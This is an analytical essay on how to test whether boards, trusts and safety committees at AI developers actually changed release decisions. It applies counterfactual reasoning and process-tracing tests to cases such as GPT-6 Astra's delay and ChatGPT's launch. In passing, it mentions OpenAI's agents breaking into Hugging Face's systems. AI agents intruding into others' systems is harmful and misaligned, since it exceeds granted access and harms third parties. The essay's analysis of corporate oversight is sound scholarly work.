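# Process-tracing tests for claims that a board, trust or committee at an AI developer changed a decision

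## The bodies that oversee AI developers and the claims made for them

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have created governance bodies meant to restrain their own management, meaning the chief executive and the staff who run the company and propose its decisions. These boards, trusts and committees have formal power to oversee, advise or overrule management. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit board with a safety committee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that appoints some of its directors. Supporters credit these bodies with delaying releases and altering plans, while critics think they mostly approve what management has already chosen.

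If a safety committee asks a developer to hold back a model and the model comes out a month later than planned, the committee may have caused the delay. But the engineers may already have known that a safeguard was failing and moved the date a week before the committee asked. The committee's letter would be the same in both cases. An intervention is an act of a governance body without which management would have done something different, while ratification is approval of a course that management would have taken anyway. Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the letter, and it helps to know first what each body is allowed to do.

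### OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter, and the nonprofit (now the OpenAI Foundation) kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for twenty concessions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed much of the restructuring, has analyzed in detail. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests.

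The two boards have nearly the same members, which makes it harder to show that either one caused a decision to change. According to Not For Private Gain, only one director, Zico Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board without also sitting on the corporation's, and ten months after the restructuring OpenAI had still not named the second such director that the agreements require within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced on September 9, 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board, which may meet the requirement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If a director supports a launch plan on one board and then votes to delay it on the other, the director may have changed his mind, so the vote does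 not clearly show that one board overruled the other.

Most of the claims about delayed releases concern a smaller group, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which was fairly weak at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior staff also sat on it, among them the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee could hardly restrain management, because managers made up more than half of it.

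In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Sam Altman left the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) states that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and have the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could order a delay alone. The update also reports that the committee had reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, but not whether the review changed anything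 about the launch.

Under the agreements of October 2025, the SSC can require the corporation to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The change was that OpenAI had now made the promise to two attorneys general, and would have to answer to them if it ignored its own committee.

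The limits of the power are still unclear. The committee's approval right covers only "safety and security" matters, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what counts as one. The nonprofit's board has not released the written consent that set out the committee's authority. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help with oversight, and the committee's members are part-time. A part-time committee without staff learns about a model mostly from the managers it oversees, which limits what it can object to.

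### Bodies that advise, share or appoint

The Safety Advisory Group sits below the board and consists of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It dates from the first version of the company's safety rules in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. Under the current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), company leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. Leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without its participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster", in the framework's word. On paper it is the weakest of these bodies, but it is the closest to the test results and sees them before any director does.

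The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its long-standing investor and partner Microsoft, reviews the most capable models before release. The two companies have published little about its rules. Unusually, some of its members work for Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. If those members objected to a release, their reason could be worry about harm or ordinary commercial caution, and any delay that followed would look the same in both cases.

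Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from decisions about any particular release. Its trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Their formal power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors through a special class of shares, and under the plan the company published in 2023, the number they elect grows over time to a majority of the board. If the trust ever changes a decision about a model, it will probably do so by electing a director who persuades other directors to press management. A claim that the trust restrained Anthropic therefore needs separate evidence for each of these steps.

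### One release through OpenAI's chain of decision

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, illustrates the company's rules well because it triggered nearly all of them. The Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could contribute to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its two thresholds are High, which requires sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical, which also requires them during development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, because it could find unknown security flaws and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

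Staff first run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as trials by outside experts. Astra's case became public at about this stage. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

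Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI also instructs the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so the rarity of its objections may not prove that it lacks power.

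For Astra this stage took several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and by September 1 it believed them sufficient. The framework has a stricter rule for cyber capabilities at the Critical level, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI gave Astra the Critical label without first writing that standard into the framework, and so improvised the safeguards when it needed them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on August 19 that OpenAI was working on a new version of the framework. Someone still had to judge that the improvised safeguards were good enough.

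On paper, OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes "all final decisions", including whether to release and whether to accept the remaining risk. The SSC has what OpenAI calls "visibility" into the process, and can review decisions and demand reports and information. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This description does not require the SSC to finish its review before the release.

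OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, six months before the restructuring, so its references to "the Board" predate the split into two boards. It lets the board reverse decisions, whereas the October 2025 agreements let the SSC itself require a halt. More than a year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, still referred readers to the April 2025 framework for details of how the company governs deployment. Anyone who wants to show that the SSC stopped something therefore has to say which set of rules it acted under.

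The public record does not show whether an oversight body caused the Astra delay. *Path to Astra* does not name the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, and neither does OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release. Both refer to the decision-maker only as "we". This is equally consistent with the advisory group finding the safeguards inadequate and leadership deferring to it, and with leadership choosing the delay itself, after the embarrassment of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and the committees agreeing afterwards.

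### Having a power, using it and making a difference

People who argue about these bodies often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a body holds a power, which charters, agreements and published rules can settle, though not always cleanly, as the SSC shows. The second is that the body used the power, which requires minutes, letters or the word of someone who was in the room. The third is that using it changed what the company did, which also requires knowing the baseline, meaning what management would have done if the body had not acted.

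In November 2025 Kolter said that his committee, the SSC, could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The public then had evidence that the committee held this power, but none that it had used it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that the commitments could turn out to be a very big deal or "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which. Kolter has since testified in court that the committee formally requested two delays. His testimony is evidence that the committee used its power, but it does not yet establish that the requests had an effect.

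The strength of an oversight body's formal powers does not show how much the body changes decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power and removed Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days. A body with almost no formal power can still change a great deal. If the Safety Advisory Group tells leadership that a safeguard does not work, and leadership had not known, the release may slip by a month even though the group could not have blocked it. A power can also have an effect without being used, if managers drop a plan because they expect the committee to refuse. It is therefore a mistake to infer how much restraint each body provides from the strength of its charter. The charter helps identify where an effect could occur, but finding out whether one did requires examining the decisions themselves.

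### Process tracing

Process tracing, a method from political science, tests a causal claim about one case against evidence of how its events unfolded. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" in the light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. He gives Alexander George and Andrew Bennett the leading role in developing it, and he traces its four tests of evidence to work that Stephen Van Evera published in 1997 and Bennett later adapted. Collier discusses a study by Nina Tannenwald of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after the Second World War. Her difficulty was much like the one here, because she had only a few decisions to study, all by one government, and nothing close enough to compare them to. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, their governance bodies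 differ in membership and powers, and few requests for delay are known. Even with many releases to study, comparing those a committee objected to with the rest would be misleading, because committees object when a model looks dangerous, which is also when managers are most inclined to wait. An investigator therefore has to examine each case individually and find out who knew what, who proposed the delay, and whether the date had already moved when the committee spoke.

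## What it means to say that a body changed a decision

Political scientists first met this problem as a question about power. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) argued that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do something the other would not otherwise do. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right side of the road. All of them do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept right without the command. A policeman who orders drivers to turn at a junction does have power over them if they turn when they would otherwise have gone straight on. Critics of the SSC suspect that it only calls for what would have happened anyway.

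Dahl added two conditions that sound trivial but can quickly rule out some claims. The act has to come before the response, and there has to be some connection through which the act could affect the response. He described a company whose top officials always obey the policies its president announces, but where the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to the president first. A claim that OpenAI's board changed the 2022 release of ChatGPT may fail the second condition. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing the chatbot "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If the directors learned of the release only when it happened, nothing they said afterwards can have changed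 the decision to release it.

Applied to AI developers, Dahl's definition becomes a sentence with slots:

*Had governance body B not done A, management would have done X rather than Y at time t.*

A is a particular act, such as a vote, a letter or a refusal to approve. Y is what management did, X is the baseline, and t is the date at which someone compares Y with X. If the sentence is true, the act was an intervention. Kolter's testimony that the SSC formally requested two delays provides B and A but not X.

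Whether a decision would have been different without an act is rarely a yes-or-no question, and Dahl allowed for degrees. He measured power as the probability of the response given the act, minus its probability without the act. In his example, a student named Jones has a one-in-a-hundred chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays the same and Dahl's power is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred and Dahl's power is 0.98.

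The same subtraction guards against giving a committee too much credit. Suppose a committee asks for ten delays and gets nine, but management would have delayed seven of the ten releases anyway. The amount of power is 0.9 minus 0.7, or 0.2. If a request never makes management less willing to wait, the committee's requests caused only two of the nine delays.

### Rather than what?

The words "rather than" matter in the sentence because, as Fearon (1991) points out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, nobody can explain why an event occurred without explaining why it occurred rather than something else. Researchers often say they want to explain a particular event, such as the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, without saying what they are comparing it to. Fearon argues that they have nothing to explain until they name the alternative.

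The claim that the SSC changed the release of GPT-6 Astra has the same gap. It could mean that the model came out on September 3 instead of an earlier date, in which case the claim should specify the earlier date. It could also be about scope, meaning who could use the model at first and for what. For example, a committee might leave the date unchanged but persuade management to start with fewer customers.

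A committee can easily get too much credit for a decision about safeguards. If engineers had been building a filter against cyberattacks for weeks, and the committee asked them to cover one more type of request, the committee changed what the filter covers but did not cause the company to have a filter.

Finally, a committee might change only the stated reasons for a decision. For example, management might put off a launch because it is short of computing capacity. If the committee then writes a letter about safety and the company's announcement cites safety, the public will see a safety delay, even though the committee changed only the explanation. This is hard for the public to detect because the announcement is often the only evidence it has.

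Dahl criticized a well-known study of a Southern city for not separating influence over one issue from influence over another. Its author had asked local leaders which ten people on a list of forty they would choose to decide on a project for the community, and concluded that a small group ran the city. But he had not asked separately about taxes, schools and new industry, so the answers could not show whether the same few people prevailed on every issue or different people prevailed on different ones. Asking whether the SSC "restrains OpenAI" has the same defect. Dahl also found no single scale for comparing different sorts of response, so there is no natural way to combine a week's delay and an extra safeguard into one score.

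### Kinds of change

Suppose that management plans to release a model on June 1 to all its paying customers. A body that takes a position on the plan can end up in any of these situations:

| Kind | What management would have done (X) | What management did (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Release on June 1 | Cancel the release |
| Delay | Release on June 1 | Release the same model in July |
| Added conditions | Release on June 1 as planned | Release on June 1 with another safeguard, or to fewer customers |
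| Ratification | Release on June 1 | Release on June 1, with the body's approval |
| Ignored advice | Release on June 1 | Release on June 1, against the body's advice |

Real cases mix these. A delay is often the time it takes to meet an added condition, and a delay with no end date may become a reversal. The date of comparison matters most for delays. On June 15 the body has plainly made a difference, because customers do not have the model. By August they have the same model they would have had anyway, and the only remaining difference is what happened, or did not happen, because of the month's delay.

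Neither ratification nor ignored advice changes what management does, so neither is an intervention, although the minutes would look different. Ignored advice at least shows that the body had its own view. Ratification is harder to interpret, because a careful committee should approve a safe model. A committee that approves everything may be lax, or it may have seen only good proposals.

Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves as a sign of which side each senator had worked for. Dahl saw that a senator who took no position, guessed how the majority would go and voted with it would rank at the top, and he called this the problem of the chameleon. A safety committee that waits to see what management wants and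 then endorses it would also have a perfect record of agreement with the company's decisions, so counting its approvals would not show that it had no influence. Dahl's remedy was to observe what people did before the vote. That was nearly impossible in the Senate, and for a company's committee it depends on who kept notes.

A change in a decision is also different from a change in an outcome. If a developer adds a filter because a committee insisted on it, and attackers find a way around it on the first day, the committee has changed the decision but the public is no safer. If a committee's objection leaks and customers hold off buying, the outcome changes even though management went ahead as planned. Supporters of these bodies tend to move from "the committee added a safeguard" to "the committee made the release safer", but the second claim needs separate evidence about how well the safeguard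 worked.

### What makes a baseline credible

Nobody observes what the developer would have decided without the body. Fearon writes that in a single-case study, an argument about what would have happened gets its credibility from independently supported general principles and from facts about the case. For a release, the principle might be that companies under competitive pressure launch a model once they believe it meets their own rules. The facts would include the launch calendar and what the engineers were working on.

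*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six criteria for a good counterfactual, which Virmajoki (2020) quotes and criticizes one by one in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. A counterfactual should specify what changes and what the change affects. It should link the two by principles consistent with one another and with the imagined change. It should alter as few well-established historical facts as possible, and fit what is known from theory and statistics. The principles behind it should also have implications that someone can check elsewhere.

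Under what Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal-rewrite rule, a counterfactual should alter few facts, so an investigator should imagine removing one letter rather than the whole committee. Supposing that the SSC had not sent its letter on Tuesday changes very little, whereas supposing that OpenAI had never had an SSC also changes the company's agreements with two attorneys general, what its staff expect of a launch review, and perhaps who works there. Virmajoki doesn't think the rule always applies, because a far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, but he grants that far-fetched scenarios are hard to evaluate because there is nothing to compare them with. Fearon similarly expects that small causes, such as specific policy decisions, will be easier to defend than big ones, such as nationalism.

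Removing even one letter from the imagined history takes care. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten for breakfast if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have had bread. The answer depends on how the oatmeal disappears, and he recommends simply deleting it and leaving the rest of the kitchen unchanged.

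To judge whether a safety committee's objection delayed a model's release, an investigator has to ask what managers would have done with the same alarming test results but without the committee's letter. A careless investigator instead imagines a case in which the committee did not object, most likely because the model looked safe. Management would have released that model on time, so the investigator concludes that the objection caused the delay, when the danger may have caused both. This is probably the most common mistake in arguments about these bodies, and it always favors the committee.

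Fearon discusses the general version of this problem using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "cotenability." A supposition is cotenable with the other facts in a scenario if those facts could still have held had the supposition been true. One of his examples is a dispute about the origins of the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that if Europe's leaders had understood the strength of defense in 1914, the crisis would probably have stayed a minor quarrel between Austria and Serbia. Scott Sagan replied that purely defensive armies could not have protected their countries' allies, which might have led to other wars. In Sagan's view, removing the leaders' belief in attack would have changed other facts about 1914 too.

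An investigator should ask what else would have been different without the committee's letter. If the Safety Advisory Group would have objected in the SSC's place, the baseline includes that objection, and the case has several sufficient causes. Saying that the committee's members were too worried to have kept silent is not a good reply to this question. The social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument, that a counterfactual is illegitimate if theory says its starting point could not have happened. Fearon replies that whether an event had to occur has no direct bearing on whether it caused something else.

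The statistical criterion is the easiest to apply and probably the most neglected. People who claim that a letter delayed a release usually assume that management otherwise keeps its launch dates. An investigator can check this assumption by looking at launches that no committee objected to. If half of those also slipped by a few weeks, a similar delay after a letter is weak evidence that the letter caused it.

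Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recommends that counterfactual predictions cover a short period and account for strategic behavior that might return history to its original course, since people whose plans fail look for other ways to get what they want. Managers who cannot release a model this month may release a smaller version or resubmit the same proposal with a stronger presentation. Levy also recommends testing each counterfactual against competing ones. For a release, investigators would write down at least two baselines, such as a launch on the planned day and a two-week delay that management chose itself, and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

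### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, the clearest case of a governance body at an AI developer acting against management's wishes. Several people involved testified about the removal when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026. Helen Toner, a director in 2023, said the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

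Mira Murati, the technology chief, briefly took over. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay despite her own complaints about him, and that she feared the company would end up "completely blowing up". Employees protested, and Altman returned five days after his removal. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

None of this testimony suggests that Altman was about to leave, so we can be about as confident as such cases allow that he would have remained chief executive if the board had not voted. The vote removed him from the post for five days. He was chief executive again on the sixth, so the board's effect on who held the post lasted less than a week.

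Levy warns that people in an imagined history may push events back to their original course, and here the employees did so in reality. The sentence with slots fits them too. Had the employees not protested, the board would have kept Altman out rather than reinstated him. Sutskever's testimony supports this. He said he changed his mind and signed a letter calling for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He gave this explanation under oath more than two years later, but it does him little credit as a director, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

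The vote had a lasting effect on who sat on the board. Without it, Toner and McCauley would very likely still have been directors in December 2023. It is much less certain that they would have been directors a year later, because Toner describes a conflict with Altman over oversight that predated the vote and could have led to their departure anyway.

This was presumably the opposite of what the directors wanted. Dahl calls effects like this negative power. In his example, a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy, who would otherwise have stayed home, goes swimming. Dahl's measure of power does not depend on what the person exercising it intended. A board can therefore change an outcome a great deal without restraining anybody, and anyone who counts November 2023 as proof that OpenAI's board was powerful should say whether they mean that it changed the outcome or that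 it restrained someone.

OpenAI might not have created the SSC six months later, or not in that form, if the directors had never acted. That alone is weak grounds for crediting the board with the committee, because the counterfactual test is too easy to satisfy. Fearon calls this the Cleopatra's nose problem, after Pascal's remark that a shorter nose would have altered the course of Western history. The length of the nose might pass the test for almost anything that happened afterwards, including the First World War. Fearon suggests that a cause must also make the particular outcome more likely than the many others that could have followed. The board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive could have led to a new safety committee, a weaker board or no change at all, and the testimony does not show that it favored the committee. Toner's account also does not trace the vote to a particular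 release, so we learn little from the episode about whether directors could have changed one.

### The objection that nobody can know

Many historians would reject this counterfactual reasoning. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen, and E. H. Carr dismissed such speculation as "parlour games". According to Levy, Carr objected that counterfactuals are arbitrary in where they begin, speculative about what follows and self-serving in their conclusions. Goodman made the more basic point that no one can test a counterfactual directly against evidence.

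The main worry here is that people will choose counterfactuals that serve their own interests, which Levy calls "counterfactuals of convenience". A company facing regulators benefits from a story in which its safety committee held it back, and the committee's members have reputations to protect. Critics who have already decided that the committee has no real influence will assume that every delay would have happened without it.

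However, critics of these bodies also rely on counterfactuals. A critic who says that a board merely approves what management has chosen is claiming that management would have done the same without it. Fearon argues that nobody can make causal claims from a handful of cases without such assumptions, so researchers can only choose whether to state them. Someone who refuses to discuss what would have happened therefore cannot say whether these bodies matter.

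Evidence can also count against a counterfactual, even if it cannot test one directly. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, argues that factual and counterfactual claims differ in degree, not in kind. His best example is the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy administration officials maintained that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would never have sent missiles to Cuba had Kennedy acted more decisively beforehand, and this became the conventional wisdom. Evidence that came out under Gorbachev suggested that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and had sent the missiles secretly because he expected the American navy to stop an open shipment. The counterfactual depended on what Khrushchev believed, which historians could investigate.

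It is easier to establish what a company would have done otherwise than to do the same for most historical subjects, because companies write down what they expect to do. Levy observes that people in the past chose among the futures they imagined, and that a historian who wants to understand their choices has to recover those futures. At an AI developer, they might survive in a launch calendar, a draft announcement or a booking of computing capacity for the first week. Plans slip, so they don't show exactly what would have happened, but they are much better evidence than a guess.

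None of this makes a baseline certain. Fearon claims only that some arguments about what would have happened are more credible than others. If the plans are missing and the people involved disagree, the right conclusion is that nobody outside the company knows whether the body changed the decision.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Lebow reports an experiment in which he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when some peaceful ending to the missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two questions are logically the same, but the experts saw much more room for a different outcome when they considered the violent endings. Anyone interviewing a director or an engineer about a delayed release should therefore ask both when the delay became certain and when an on-time release was last possible. If the two dates are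 weeks apart, the witness's memory is not enough to establish whether the committee's letter arrived in time to affect the decision.

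## Hoop, smoking-gun, straw-in-the-wind and doubly decisive tests

Suppose investigators find a letter in which a safety committee asked for more testing, and the launch was delayed the day after the committee sent it. How strongly the letter supports the claim that the committee caused the delay depends on two properties of evidence that Van Evera called certainty and uniqueness. Evidence is certain if the claim could not be true without it, and unique if it would not exist unless the claim were true. Dowding, in *Process Tracing*, quotes Van Evera's description of a unique prediction as "a forecast not made by other known theories". Dowding prefers the words "precise" and "distinctive" because Van Evera's terms have other meanings that can mislead. Certainty, for instance, does not refer to how sure anyone is that the letter is genuine.

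### From two questions to four tests

Some evidence must exist if a claim is true, so the claim is false if a thorough search doesn't find that evidence. Some evidence would exist only if the claim is true, so finding it shows that the claim is true. A piece of evidence can have one of these properties, both or neither, and each combination makes a different test. A claim passes a test when investigators find the evidence and fails when they don't. The effects in the table follow Collier.

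| | Not unique: the evidence could exist even if the claim were false | Unique: the evidence would exist only if the claim were true |
|---|---|---|
| **Not certain: the claim could be true without the evidence** | *Straw in the wind.* Passing makes the claim slightly more plausible and its rivals slightly less. Failing does the reverse. | *Smoking gun.* Passing confirms the claim and substantially weakens its rivals. Failing somewhat weakens the claim and somewhat strengthens its rivals. |
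| **Certain: the claim could not be true without the evidence** | *Hoop.* Passing keeps the claim alive and somewhat weakens its rivals. Failing eliminates the claim and somewhat strengthens its rivals. | *Doubly decisive.* Passing confirms the claim and eliminates its rivals. Failing eliminates the claim and substantially strengthens its rivals. |

Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead with a shattered skull. Straker had a bill for expensive women's clothing in his pocket, and his wife knew nothing about the dress. This is a straw in the wind, since it suggests that he needed money but doesn't prove it. Fitzroy Simpson, who had been lurking around the stable, carried a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test and remains a suspect. Someone had drugged the stable boy with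 opium hidden in curried mutton from Straker's household. Collier treats this as a smoking gun, because the plan to drug the boy must have started in that household.

Simpson was also a timid man. If a timid man could never have struck such a savage blow, he fails a hoop test and Holmes can rule him out. If it is merely unlikely, his timidity is straw-in-the-wind evidence and he remains a suspect. Collier uses the example to warn that the four categories are not rigid, because which test applies depends partly on investigators' assumptions about the world. For example, someone who believes that OpenAI's leaders never release a major model without briefing the SSC will take a missing briefing as proof that the committee did not shape the release, while someone who thinks that Kolter, its chair, sometimes gets a phone call instead will take it as only weak evidence of that.

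### Hoop tests: did the body know in time?

A simple hoop test follows from Dahl's condition that the act come before the response. The governance body must have known of the choice before it was final. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, explains that every process-tracing test combines facts about the case with a generalization. Near-platitudes often make the best generalizations because hardly anyone doubts them, but a mistaken one can ruin the inference. The generalization here, that a body must know of a choice to affect it, has an exception in anticipated reaction, where management adjusts a proposal in advance because it expects the body to object. Failing the test therefore rules out an intervention by the body, but it does not show that the body's existence made no difference.

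If the former directors are right, OpenAI's board fails this test for the release of ChatGPT. Helen Toner told a podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). She gave a similar account under oath to the jury in Musk's lawsuit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner lost her seat in the fight over Altman's removal, so she has a reason to describe him unfavorably. She also said on the podcast that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation when directors raised a concern (Fortune, 2024).

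Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the dispute, and Larry Summers, then a fellow director, replied in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" and had built it on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months, as Business Insider reported. This is a reason why management might not have thought the launch worth reporting to the board. But Taylor and Summers were not saying that anyone did report it, so their reply does not help the claim about the board pass the hoop test.

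The reply leaves open which decision is at issue. If it was the decision to release GPT-3.5 at all, investigators should ask what the directors knew eight months earlier, which Toner's remark about Twitter does not settle. If it was the decision to release a chatbot to the public, the directors learned of it on social media, too late to influence or approve it, so it would be wrong to say they rubber-stamped the launch.

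The test should apply to the outside directors, or to the board when it meets as a board. Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were both directors in November 2022, so some directors certainly knew about the launch, but they knew as executives. If their knowledge counted, any company whose chief executive sits on the board would pass the test automatically.

### The Deployment Safety Board

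The Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft raises a similar problem, but the companies dispute the facts. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the joint board and went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed the model before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*.

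Microsoft had earlier given a more reassuring account in a statement for the British government's 2023 request for AI companies' safety policies. It wrote that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021 and had "exercised this review process" on several models, including GPT-4. This statement and Campbell's could both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the general release in 2023. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* noted that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed a set of allegations, including that Altman had failed to share information about the test.

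Comparing the date the first Indian user received an answer from GPT-4 with the date the board finished its review would settle most of this. If the review finished later, the board neither changed nor ratified the Indian test. OpenAI's advice to Microsoft would count as ignored advice, but it came from one of the companies, not their joint board. The wider release that followed was a separate decision, so a claim that the board influenced it needs its own test.

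The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is thinner. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended at trial that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume those facts, so his answer is not evidence that they happened. Molo also asked Altman about four former colleagues who had testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman said that he did not agree with them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but this general denial does not explain what happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

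If Molo is right, the Deployment Safety Board had no influence through a review, because there was no review. But the people Altman allegedly told that the model needed none must have known about the model, and any of them who sat on the board could have objected informally. Having a review and knowing about a release are separate hoop tests, and a body can fail the first and pass the second.

### How demanding a test is

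Collier's table implies that passing a hoop test proves little. Mahoney thinks passing is trivial if the evidence nearly always exists, whether or not the claim is true, but counts for a good deal if the evidence is rare. He takes an example from Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who argued that women in the Indian state of Kerala have a relatively high status. If they do, women there should live fairly long and be able to read, which was unusual in India when Drèze and Sen wrote. Kerala passed this test, and because few states would have, the result gives their claim real support.

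By this standard, the hoop test of whether the body knew in time is easy for the SSC to pass. If company leaders brief the committee on major releases, as OpenAI has promised, it knows about nearly all of them, including those it never affects. A briefing is therefore almost no evidence that the SSC influenced a launch. The same test would have been harder for the outside directors of 2022 to pass, since by Toner's account they were often uninformed.

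Smoking-gun tests also differ in difficulty, and Mahoney focuses on what it means to fail them. Failing a test that true claims of its kind usually pass is strong evidence against a claim. Drèze and Sen considered the claim that people in Kerala ate too little. Widespread severe undernutrition would have confirmed it, and such undernutrition was common in India. Kerala had comparatively little, which is a strong reason to doubt the claim.

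In the ChatGPT dispute, a single email would prove the claim that management told the outside directors about the launch beforehand. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed Altman's removal, examined more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. Taylor and Summers relied on that review in their reply, so they were well placed to mention such an email if one existed, but they argued instead that the launch was minor. The lack of any such email in their reply counts in Toner's favor, but it does not prove her right, because WilmerHale was investigating the removal, not the launch.

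Outsiders have to be careful with this kind of reasoning, because a test that is easy for a law firm with full access may be nearly impossible for a journalist. The public rarely sees messages in which a manager postpones a launch at a committee's request, so it learns almost nothing about whether the committee changed the decision from not seeing one.

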